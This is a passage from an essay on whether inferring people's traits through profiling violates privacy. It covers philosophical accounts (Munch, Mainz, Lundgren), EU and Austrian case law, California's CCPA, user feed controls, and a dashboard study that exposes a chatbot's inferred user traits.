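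Munch addresses this difference by asking whether the reasons privacy violations are bad still apply when the snooper can only reach a high probability. One reason is that people may misuse what they learn. An employer who avoids promoting pregnant women will pass over a candidate he thinks is 85% likely to be pregnant, whether that figure came from a stolen medical file or from a model. Another is that people have an interest in choosing how they present themselves to others, and a confident guess can defeat this choice nearly as well as knowledge can.

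The comparison with the X-ray works only when the prediction is about as reliable. The imaginary store's "new parent" label, which was right 39% of the time, is a poor substitute for looking, but a store that combined five weak signs of pregnancy could be right up to 83% of the time. The argument therefore gets stronger as models improve, and on this view, making profiles more accurate in response to complaints would make them more like the X-ray.

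Mainz does not attempt a full reply, but he thinks the Inference Principle can explain why the two neighbours seem different. The one with the model started from information he held legitimately, while the other looked into a safe he had no right to look into. For Mainz, the wrong lies in how someone gets the information, whereas for Munch it depends on what the information allows people to do to Bea. They would disagree about an employer who is not allowed to ask applicants whether they are pregnant and buys a pregnancy score instead. Many applicants would think the employer had found another way to ask. Mainz could still condemn the employer for discriminating, but if the data behind the score were legitimate, he would have to say that the score itself did not violate the applicants' privacy.

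### Traits inferred from other people's data

Tim could guess how Jones votes only because other truck owners had disclosed how they vote. Philosophers call it a privacy dependency when what one person shares about herself lets others infer something about someone else. Such dependencies raise the questions of whether people do wrong by sharing the information and whether a company does wrong by drawing the inference.

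Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, consider people who reveal facts about others by sharing facts about themselves. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he is predisposed to a heart disease and posts the result online. His identical twin, Carl, is furious. Carl had taken a similar test years before and told nobody, because the result would have revealed Peter's predisposition too. Peter says he is free to share facts about himself, but Carl objects that Peter has also published a fact about Carl.

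Munch and Mainz don't decide between the brothers, but they argue that Carl's complaint cannot support a general rule. A duty is fair only if the people who have it can find out what it requires. Suppose Miles tells a friend he is worried about his brother and carefully leaves out anything medical, but the friend has read enough medical journals to guess the illness. If Miles had a duty not to reveal anything that lets others infer private facts about his brother, he would have broken it without being able to know. Most sharing resembles Miles's case more than Peter's. DNA is exceptional because everybody knows it reveals facts about relatives.

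By the same reasoning, people should not lose rights by accident. When Milton tells a friend where he spent his holiday, he can't know what she will infer from it. Munch and Mainz conclude that it would be unfair to treat him as having waived any right against her inferences, though they leave open whether he has such a right. This is hard to reconcile with the Inference Principle, because Mainz earlier wrote that someone who waives her right over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from it. He can hold both positions only if there is no right against inference to waive.

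People's data can expose others in two quite different ways, and the difference affects who is responsible. Peter's post gives away Carl's condition completely. A woman who joined Target's baby registry mostly helped to establish a rule, that pregnant women buy more lotion. If the registry had 10,000 members, her own purchases could change the estimated share of pregnant women who buy lotion by at most

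1 / 10,000 = 0.01 percentage points

and Target would have found the same pattern without her. It would be odd to blame her for exposing other customers, and asking each member for permission would not protect them either, since Target would need only some members to agree.

Mainz discusses a person with no Facebook account who discovers that Facebook has inferred his politics from his friends' declared views. Mainz thinks Facebook does not violate the person's right to privacy by inferring this, because everyone makes similar guesses about friends of friends. He accepts that Facebook may have obtained the friends' names improperly, by encouraging users to upload their contacts, and that it may do wrong by using the guess to manipulate a voter.

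Munch and Mainz are more open to putting duties on whoever exploits the dependencies. They mention that companies might have a duty not to exploit them, and that people might collectively owe one another some regulation, as they do with pollution. Their argument for excusing Miles also seems harder to apply to a company. Miles couldn't know what his friend would infer, whereas a company that trains a model to find pregnant customers knows what it is trying to infer.

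### Trying to find out

Privacy might also be at stake when nobody learns anything. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency had been collecting internet and phone data on a huge scale. Nobody at the agency looked at most of it. If people lose privacy only when somebody learns a fact about them, most of those affected lost none. Yet many people think the agency violated their rights.

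Munch, in *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, explains this by separating privacy from the right to privacy. He accepts that people lose privacy only when someone learns a fact about them. But what the right forbids, he argues, is a kind of activity, namely inquiry. Someone inquires when they want the answer to a question and take steps towards it. He illustrates the account with three cases:

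- Barrack hides a camera in Dough's house but never watches the footage.
- Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs about her.
- Sophia buys an X-ray device in order to spy on Miranda but never uses it.

On Munch's account, Dough and Linda lose no privacy, since nobody learns a fact about them, but Barrack and Shoshana violate their rights by trying to learn one. Sophia has only acquired the means to inquire, so she has not violated Miranda's right. The account gives only a necessary condition for a violation. People inquire into one another all the time, and Munch leaves the question of which inquiries are wrong to other arguments.

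Applied to profiling, the account focuses on the search for a trait rather than the resulting label. Target's attempt to identify pregnant customers, even those who didn't want it to know, is a clear case of inquiry. On this account, if any of the women Target scored could complain, all of them could, including those who weren't pregnant and the pregnant women its model missed, because it had checked every one.

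A feed that never names a trait is harder to classify. Facebook's models predict which posts Ana will find relevant, and no one at the company needs to ask whether she has a baby. The company is inquiring into what she will click on, but not obviously into her family. Munch discusses a similar case, where a man playing with an X-ray machine points it at a wall and accidentally sees into a woman's house. He answers that the right also covers careless acts that could form part of an inquiry. It is unclear whether that extends to a list of unlabeled numbers from which an engineer could recover Ana's family circumstances.

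Lundgren (2026), in *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy*, argues that the inquiry account must be rejected. He thinks there was no special puzzle to solve, because many rights forbid endangering a thing as well as damaging it. A drunk driver who hits nobody has still wronged the people he endangered. Lundgren thinks someone can likewise violate the right to privacy by putting another person's privacy at substantial risk, as Barrack does when he records footage that he could watch at any time.

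Munch had already objected to an earlier version of this view that Shoshana might be such a hopeless reasoner that she poses almost no risk to Linda, and yet she should not be reading the diary. That seems right about diaries. But Lundgren doubts that verdicts about such cases reveal much about what privacy is, and a theory of risk has practical advantages. It gives a company a reason to delete what it holds. If a stored profile has a 1% chance of leaking each year, the chance that it leaks within *n* years is

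1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 1% over 13 months, the period for which Amazon keeps its store profiles in the European Union, and nearly 10% over ten years. The inquiry account has less to offer here, since a company that has finished inquiring may simply be storing the answer.

### Four hard cases

The theories differ on the cases of a detective, a friend, a mistake and a guess that nobody reads. In the table, "possible" means that the theory allows for a violation but that establishing one takes further argument.

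| Case | Inference Principle | Intentional waiver | Inquiry account | Risk view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detective reasons from public clues | No violation | Infringement, often justified | Possible | Possible |
| A friend can't help guessing a pregnancy | No violation | None unless she tells others | No violation | Probably none |
| A system guesses wrongly | Probably none | Unclear | Possible | Possible if it could easily have been right |
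| No human ever sees the guess | No violation | Unclear | Possible | Possible if someone could easily look |

The detective is the easiest of the four to accept. Rumbold and Wilson say that catching a murderer can justify learning some details of a suspect's life and sharing them with some colleagues, but not learning everything or telling the public. Defenders of the Inference Principle don't have to justify his inferences, but they would also have no privacy objection if he deduced a suspect's sexual orientation after it had stopped mattering to the case.

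A friend notices at dinner that Ana refuses wine and leaves the room twice, and it occurs to her that Ana may be pregnant. Even Rumbold and Wilson don't blame her for the thought, though she must still keep it to herself. If she starts counting weeks or asks Ana's sister leading questions, she is inquiring, and a critic of profiling can object to that. People would call her nosy, which suggests that ordinary manners already distinguish between noticing and trying to find out. A profiling system resembles the nosy friend because it is built to find things out.

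Wrong inferences are a problem for nearly every account of privacy. If privacy depends on what others know, an adult whom Reddit takes for a teenager has lost none, because Reddit has learned nothing true about his age. Mainz finds it strange to say that false beliefs about people violate their right to privacy, and stipulates that the inferences in his examples are correct. Munch considers a gay man whose data make it extremely probable that he is not gay. One might say that others have learned nothing about him, or that they have learned a true fact about probability. American law gives more support to complaints about false information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists publicity that puts someone in a false light among the four privacy wrongs that the legal scholar William Prosser identified in court decisions. Lundgren (2025), in *Can Deepfakes Violate an Individual’s Moral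 Right to Privacy?*, calls the question of whether using or spreading false information can violate the moral right to privacy "highly contentious".

The inquiry account fits mistaken inferences most naturally, because a company that searches a man's records for signs that he is gay does the same thing to him whether the search succeeds or fails. It also fits the case of Linda, whose diary Shoshana misread. But it leaves out how others treat people because of a false label, which is usually what bothers them. The adult on Reddit wants his account back, and he would want it just as much if Reddit had picked his age at random. His objection becomes one about privacy when Reddit asks for his passport to correct the mistake.

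Most profiling produces guesses that no human sees, so this case matters most in practice. Amazon's software puts an account in the "Males" audience and chooses an advert, and normally no employee looks. If privacy depends on what people know, the customer has lost no privacy. Munch holds that groups can inquire as well as individuals, so a company could violate the right she describes without its staff learning anything. Lundgren's concern with risk is reasonable in light of TikTok's dashboard, because the viewing data were harmless only as long as no employee misused them. People who find neither argument convincing can still object to what the software does with the guess, but their complaint is then about treatment, not privacy.

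### Whether feeling violated is evidence

Samaritans withdrew Radar because people were angry, but their anger doesn't prove that the app violated their rights. Feelings can mislead in both directions. Ana may feel spied on because of nappy adverts that a company sent to her whole postcode, while Bea feels nothing if she never learns about the X-ray. In Mainz's example, the non-user whose politics Facebook guessed feels violated, and Mainz thinks he is mistaken. The philosopher Molly Powell, whose abstract appears in Aarhus University's *New article by Molly Powell*, thinks philosophers have relied too much on imagined cases and gut reactions to define the right to privacy. An argument that appeals to how readers feel about Annabel or Bea is open to that criticism.

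How much users' shock or anger proves also depends on the theory. If contextual integrity is right, widespread shock is fairly direct evidence of an intrusion, because the norms of a setting are partly made up of what people in it expect of one another. On Rumbold and Wilson's theory, shock matters because companies can learn from it what people want to keep private. After the reaction to Radar, no developer could plausibly claim not to know that many people regard their despair as private. If the Inference Principle is right, anger proves nothing about the inference, though it may be a reason to check how the company got its data.

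Feelings also change as people get used to what systems can infer. If privacy depends on prevailing norms, a company could make an inference acceptable by making it until everyone expected it. Rumbold and Wilson's theory gives people more protection against this, since a woman can expect a company to guess that she is pregnant and still want to keep it private. Munch's argument about the safe gives them still more, because an employer who learns of a pregnancy can harm the woman just as much once such inferences no longer surprise her.

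## What the law and platform controls let users see, correct and refuse

Mainz and Munch disagree about whether a store wrongs Ana by working out that she has a baby. In the European Union, the GDPR governs how the store handles her personal data whether or not it violates a moral right. The store needs a legal ground for profiling her, such as her consent or a business interest that her own interests don't outweigh. She can also ask to see her data, correct them and object to their use, though these rights work better for recorded facts than for the store's guesses about her.

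### Access, correction and objection

Ana can ask the store for a copy of the data it holds about her, including what it inferred, and the store normally has a month to answer. She can also ask where the data came from and who received it. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, companies have no general duty to hand over whole documents or databases, though they may have to supply extracts. The right of access helps most when a company records its guesses in words. If a company's feed represents Ana as a few hundred unnamed numbers, the company could send her those numbers, but she would not learn what they imply about her.

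It is easy to correct a wrong birth date but hard to correct a probability. The Article 29 Working Party gave the example of a doctor's surgery whose computer places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. The entry isn't necessarily inaccurate if he never falls ill, because it states only that he is at higher risk. He may add a statement of his own, such as the result of a more detailed examination. By the same reasoning, if Ana bought the crib for her sister, a store's record that she is 39% likely to be a new parent isn't false, but a record that says "Ana has a new baby" is. Amazon's habit of stating guesses as facts made the guesses insulting, but in Europe it would also give customers a stronger claim to correction.

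The right to object is strongest against advertising. If Ana tells the store to stop profiling her for direct marketing, it has to stop, and she doesn't have to give a reason. The store may continue profiling her for other purposes if it has compelling grounds that outweigh her interests. Instagram could probably defend its age estimates this way, so for an adult it mistakes for a teenager, appealing the estimate is more useful than objecting to the profiling.

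The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes such a decision when it calculates a score that lenders rely on heavily. Targeting someone with nappy adverts would be unlikely to qualify.

### Sensitive traits that nobody stated

The GDPR protects special category data more strictly than other personal data. A company may not process it unless an exception applies, and for most commercial profiling the only realistic exception is explicit consent. The protection users get therefore depends largely on whether a guess about their health or sexuality counts as special category data.

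The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually known by its number, C-184/20. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and published parts of the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court disagreed with its Advocate General and held that a partner's name, though not sensitive in itself, falls under the stricter rules for sensitive data because it can reveal sexual orientation. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran quotes the Court's description of this inference as "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

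In 2024 the Court applied similar reasoning to a German pharmacy that sold through Amazon's marketplace. It held that orders for medicines are health data, even when no prescription is needed and the customer may be buying for somebody else. A company therefore can't avoid the rules on health data by arguing that its inference might be wrong. Because pregnancy is a health matter, the rules would have applied to Target's pregnancy model in Europe. Target would have needed each woman's explicit consent before scoring her, which would have defeated the model's purpose of identifying pregnant customers without asking them.

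It is unclear how far the ruling extends. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, warned that it could have significant practical implications because it covers any data "liable indirectly to reveal" a sensitive trait. In Kosinski and colleagues' study, ordinary Likes indirectly revealed who was gay. Read literally, the ruling would require Facebook to get explicit consent before storing a Like for a pop singer. On a narrower reading, the stricter rules apply only once a company draws the inference or sets out to draw it. This reading seems more workable, but it leaves unclear whether those rules cover a dashboard like TikTok's, since the company said it had only recorded what people watched.

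The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, bans online platforms from showing adverts using profiling based on special category data, even if the user consents. The ban covers the gay dating adverts seen by the man's wife, if the platform chose them by inferring his orientation. It doesn't cover recommendations, such as a row of lesbian romances on the living-room television.

The same law is weaker on recommendations, requiring only that very large platforms offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Choosing it changes how the platform orders the feed, but the platform may still draw inferences for other purposes, such as advertising. Users must also be able to keep that choice. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered Meta to stop switching Facebook and Instagram users back to the profiled feed when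 they reopened the app.

### The man whom Austrian Post took for an FPÖ supporter

The Austrian whose postal service inferred his politics tested several of these rights at once. *TE OGH 2021/4/15 6Ob35/21x* (2021), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof), describes how Österreichische Post, which also sold addresses to advertisers, began collecting information on the party affinities of the whole population in 2017. Polling institutes asked people anonymously about their interest in election advertising. The company combined the answers with election results and used an algorithm to work out which groups, defined by address, age, sex and other traits, were likely to welcome each party's leaflets. It then assigned the inferred affinities to individuals and sold some of this data to two political parties and an organisation close to a party.

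Journalists reported this on 7 January 2019, and within two days the board decided to give up the business. The plaintiff, a lawyer, wrote to the company in February asking what data it held about him. The company replied in May that it had rated him as a possible target for election advertising by the conservative ÖVP and the liberal Neos ("very low"), the Greens ("low") and the far-right FPÖ ("high"). It noted that each rating was a statistical extrapolation. It had not sold his data, because he was on a list of people who refuse advertising mail.

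He sued for €1,000 and an order against further processing. He complained that the company had processed political data without his consent, an objection that would have applied even if its guess had been correct. He also found the guess shameful and insulting because he had no sympathy for parties on the right-wing fringe, and said it had made him lose trust and feel exposed.

The company argued that a probability calculated for a group isn't information about any member of it. The Supreme Court disagreed. A report that sick leave at a large firm has risen is not about any one employee, but a score attached to a named man is about him, whether or not it is accurate. The company also argued that the score revealed no political opinion, since he had expressed none. The judges answered that the stricter rules exist partly to protect people from discrimination, and that people can suffer for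 opinions that others merely attribute to them. They left open whether using his address and sex to calculate the score was also unlawful.

He won the order in April 2021 even though the company had already deleted the data. The court saw a risk that the company would start again, because it still had a licence to trade addresses and still insisted that it had done nothing wrong. Philosophers struggle to explain how a false guess can violate privacy. Data protection law avoids this problem because it protects the person named in an entry, whether or not the entry reveals anything true about them.

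His claim for compensation was less successful. The lower courts had rejected it because his upset was not serious enough, and the Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allows such a threshold. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), a press release on the judgment in case C-300/21, explains that a claimant must show a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. The damage need not reach any level of seriousness, and national courts decide how much compensation to award. EU Law Live reports that one commentator found the judgment "rather disappointing" because it gave judges little help in recognising non-material damage.

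The Court of Justice doesn't decide the dispute, so the claim for €1,000 went back to Vienna. *Das Recht auf immateriellen Schadenersatz nach Art. 82 DSGVO* (Hoser, 2025) follows the case step by step and records no final Austrian ruling on the money. A court in Feldkirch awarded another man with the same complaint €800 of the €2,500 he wanted, though he claimed only to have felt disturbed, according to the law firm Freshfields. Slides by Janisch (2023) note that the appeal court in Innsbruck decided otherwise. About 2,000 people who had joined a claims platform settled out of court for up to €2.7 million, or roughly €1,350 each. Austria's Federal Administrative Court also upheld the regulator's fine, which was in the millions, according to 2B Advice's *Data protection violations in direct marketing* (2025).

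Compensation alone would not discourage a company much. Hoser cites an award of €500 to a man whom Facebook had left "massively annoyed" by answering his access request badly. Suppose that a company wrongly labels a million people, that one in a thousand finds out and sues, and that each wins €500. It pays

1,000,000 × (1/1,000) × €500 = €500,000

which is 50 cents a label. Fines and court orders therefore have to do most of the deterring. It also took a news story to prompt the access requests, and a user who has heard nothing has little reason to send one.

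### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify these rules in a package called the digital omnibus. A leaked earlier draft would have limited special protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, undoing much of C-184/20. The published proposal dropped that limit but kept a narrower definition of personal data, under which information would not be personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone from it. It would also let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. The campaigner Max Schrems called the package "the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years", IAPP reports, while an industry association wanted bolder changes.

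The package has since split into two parts. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI part on 7 May. The data protection part has moved more slowly. The campaign group EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed a first compromise among the member states in March because it removed several of the proposed changes, but still wanted the whole package rejected. In June, according to EACCNY, the governments' text kept a change to the definition of personal data but added a safeguard for when a company passes coded data to someone else. The changed definition could matter for audiences like Amazon's, where codes replace names. If a recipient can't trace the codes to people, the labels attached to them might no longer count as personal data for that recipient. Until the package becomes law, the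 existing rules apply.

### Inferences in California

California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer. Companies disputed whether they had to reveal inferences they had made themselves, so a state legislator asked the Attorney General. The Attorney General concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) that they do. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2022), the duty applies when a business drew the inference from a kind of information the law lists and used it to create a profile.

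The second part excludes trivial inferences. A shop that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel, and then deletes it, has not profiled the customer. But inferences count even if a business drew them from public records that the law doesn't cover. A company that claims trade secrecy must still disclose the inference, though not the algorithm.

Such an opinion guides courts but does not bind them. Users who can see a label cannot always delete it, because California's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer. If Ana lived in Los Angeles, she could have her orders erased, but the store could keep the label "new parent" because she never supplied it. She could ask the store to correct the label if it were wrong, and forbid the store to sell it. She would have no general right to be asked before the store inferred it.

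California law lets consumers tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, but only if the business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about them. This focus on purpose fits Munch's view that what matters is trying to find out something about a person.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law treated inferences as "economy class" personal data, giving people much less control over them than over the data used to make them. Two Court of Justice rulings worried them. In 2014 the court held that a legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself the applicant's personal data. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, but that the candidate couldn't use the right of correction to improve his answers after the exam.

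They proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, roughly those that threaten someone's privacy or reputation and are hard to verify. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify three things:

1. why the data it uses are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose;
3. whether its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

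People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. Austrian Post might have passed the third test, since it used real polls and election results. It would have struggled with the first two, because it would have had to explain why a man's address and age should decide which party can write to him. Unlike a right to correction, the proposal can therefore also help people whose labels are true.

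One criticism of Wachter and Mittelstadt is that existing law already goes further than they allowed. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (in Our Opinion)!* (2020) that the GDPR's accuracy requirement applies to opinions too. The Austrian Supreme Court's judgment against Österreichische Post also counts against the pessimistic reading, because the company relied on both of the rulings that worried Wachter and Mittelstadt and lost on both. But it lost because it lacked consent for political data. A label such as "bargain hunter" doesn't have that protection, and a court would have to stretch the rules on fairness to cover it.

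It is harder to judge whether an inference is "acceptable". Statistics can show whether a label is right more often than chance, but not whether a store should be allowed to infer that its customers are pregnant. Each company would first judge its own inferences, and regulators would have to review a great many of those judgments. Limiting the right to high-risk inferences would keep the work manageable but leave out complaints like Shannon's about the wrinkle cream. In the United States, the proposal would also face constitutional objections based on free speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down on those grounds a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing.

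### What the feed controls change

Many users will try changing a setting, though most will never send an access request. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks because a friend is having tests. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness.

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lets users adjust the topics they see in the main feed, short videos and the Explore page. Instagram also offers a full reset, after which it starts learning again from what the user does. On 13 October 2026 Meta announced similar topic controls for Facebook, where users can describe their interests in their own words. Recommendations can change within the same session, but Meta combines these descriptions with the signals it already has. TikTok lets users adjust topics and filter out keywords,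 but says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

Trattner asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with later behaviour. If a feed counted "less about cancer" as cancelling 30 watched videos, and a user watched two such videos a day because the headlines frightened her, the instruction would have no effect after 15 days, even though she hadn't changed her mind. Neither Meta nor TikTok publishes such weights. Trattner proposes that an explicit removal or pause should last until its stated end unless the user changes it, and that only the softer "show less" should adapt to later behaviour.

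The controls differ in how far back they reach, from the screen to the inference behind it.

| Control | What it changes | Does the system still infer the trait? | Does it hold against later behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed without profiling (EU) | The order of the feed | It may, for other purposes | Yes, while it stays switched on |
| Facebook and Instagram topic controls | What the feed favours | Yes | Not guaranteed |
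| TikTok topic controls | How often a subject appears | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Instagram reset | The history behind recommendations | Yes, from new behaviour | No |
| Removing an Amazon "About You" note | Whether Amazon uses that detail | It may, from the same purchases | Unclear |
| Objection to direct marketing (EU) | Adverts and the profiling behind them | Not for that purpose | Yes |

Tests of older buttons of this kind on YouTube have produced results that look contradictory. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla used data from more than 20,000 volunteers who had installed its browser extension. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel", the most effective button, prevented 43%. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick used automated accounts that watched videos on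 a topic and then tried to stop YouTube recommending it. In their tests, "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page.

The two studies measured different things, and their accounts behaved differently. After pressing the button, a person may linger over a similar video, which a bot doesn't do. If that explains much of the gap, the button works until the user's own behaviour counteracts it. That would not reassure Simpson and Semaan's interviewees, who already felt they could never relax.

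### Whether controls ease discomfort

In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a social media feed with controls for adjusting it, some of which did nothing useful. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked.

In *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls* (2014), Catherine Tucker studied a charity that was testing adverts on Facebook in 2010 when the company gave users more control over who could see their personal information. Afterwards, users were nearly twice as likely to click on the charity's personalised adverts, while its other adverts did no better than before. Advertisers were still using the same data. Companies therefore have a reason to offer controls even if they infer just as much about users, and a fall in complaints after a new settings page is weak evidence that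 the page addressed what users objected to.

Chat assistants allow a more direct test, because researchers can sometimes detect a model's guesses about a user from the model's internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers to do this for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a version of Meta's Llama 2, an open chatbot. Their interface, TalkTuner, shows these guesses beside the conversation, each with a confidence from 0 to 100%, and updates them as the person types.

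The user can also pin a guess. Clicking an arrow beside "male" makes the model act as though it were 100% confident that the user is a man, and it then rewrites its last answer. Unlike a feed instruction, the pin overrides anything the user types later, and it holds until the user removes it. Pinning also shows the user how the guess affects the answers. In one of the researchers' examples, the chatbot told a user of low socioeconomic status that there were no direct flights from Boston to Honolulu, but offered direct flights to a user of high status. A right of access would not have uncovered this difference, because no stored record contains it.

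The 19 people who tried TalkTuner liked seeing the guesses and felt more in control, and some used it to expose biased answers. This small trial of a prototype can't show whether people would keep consulting such a panel or come to find it oppressive. A pin also leaves the message itself unchanged, so another system could infer the same trait from it. The panel covers only the four traits for which the researchers trained classifiers, and a model may hold guesses about religion or illness that nobody has looked for. Adding those guesses to the panel would tell users more, but a partner or parent might read them over the user's shoulder.
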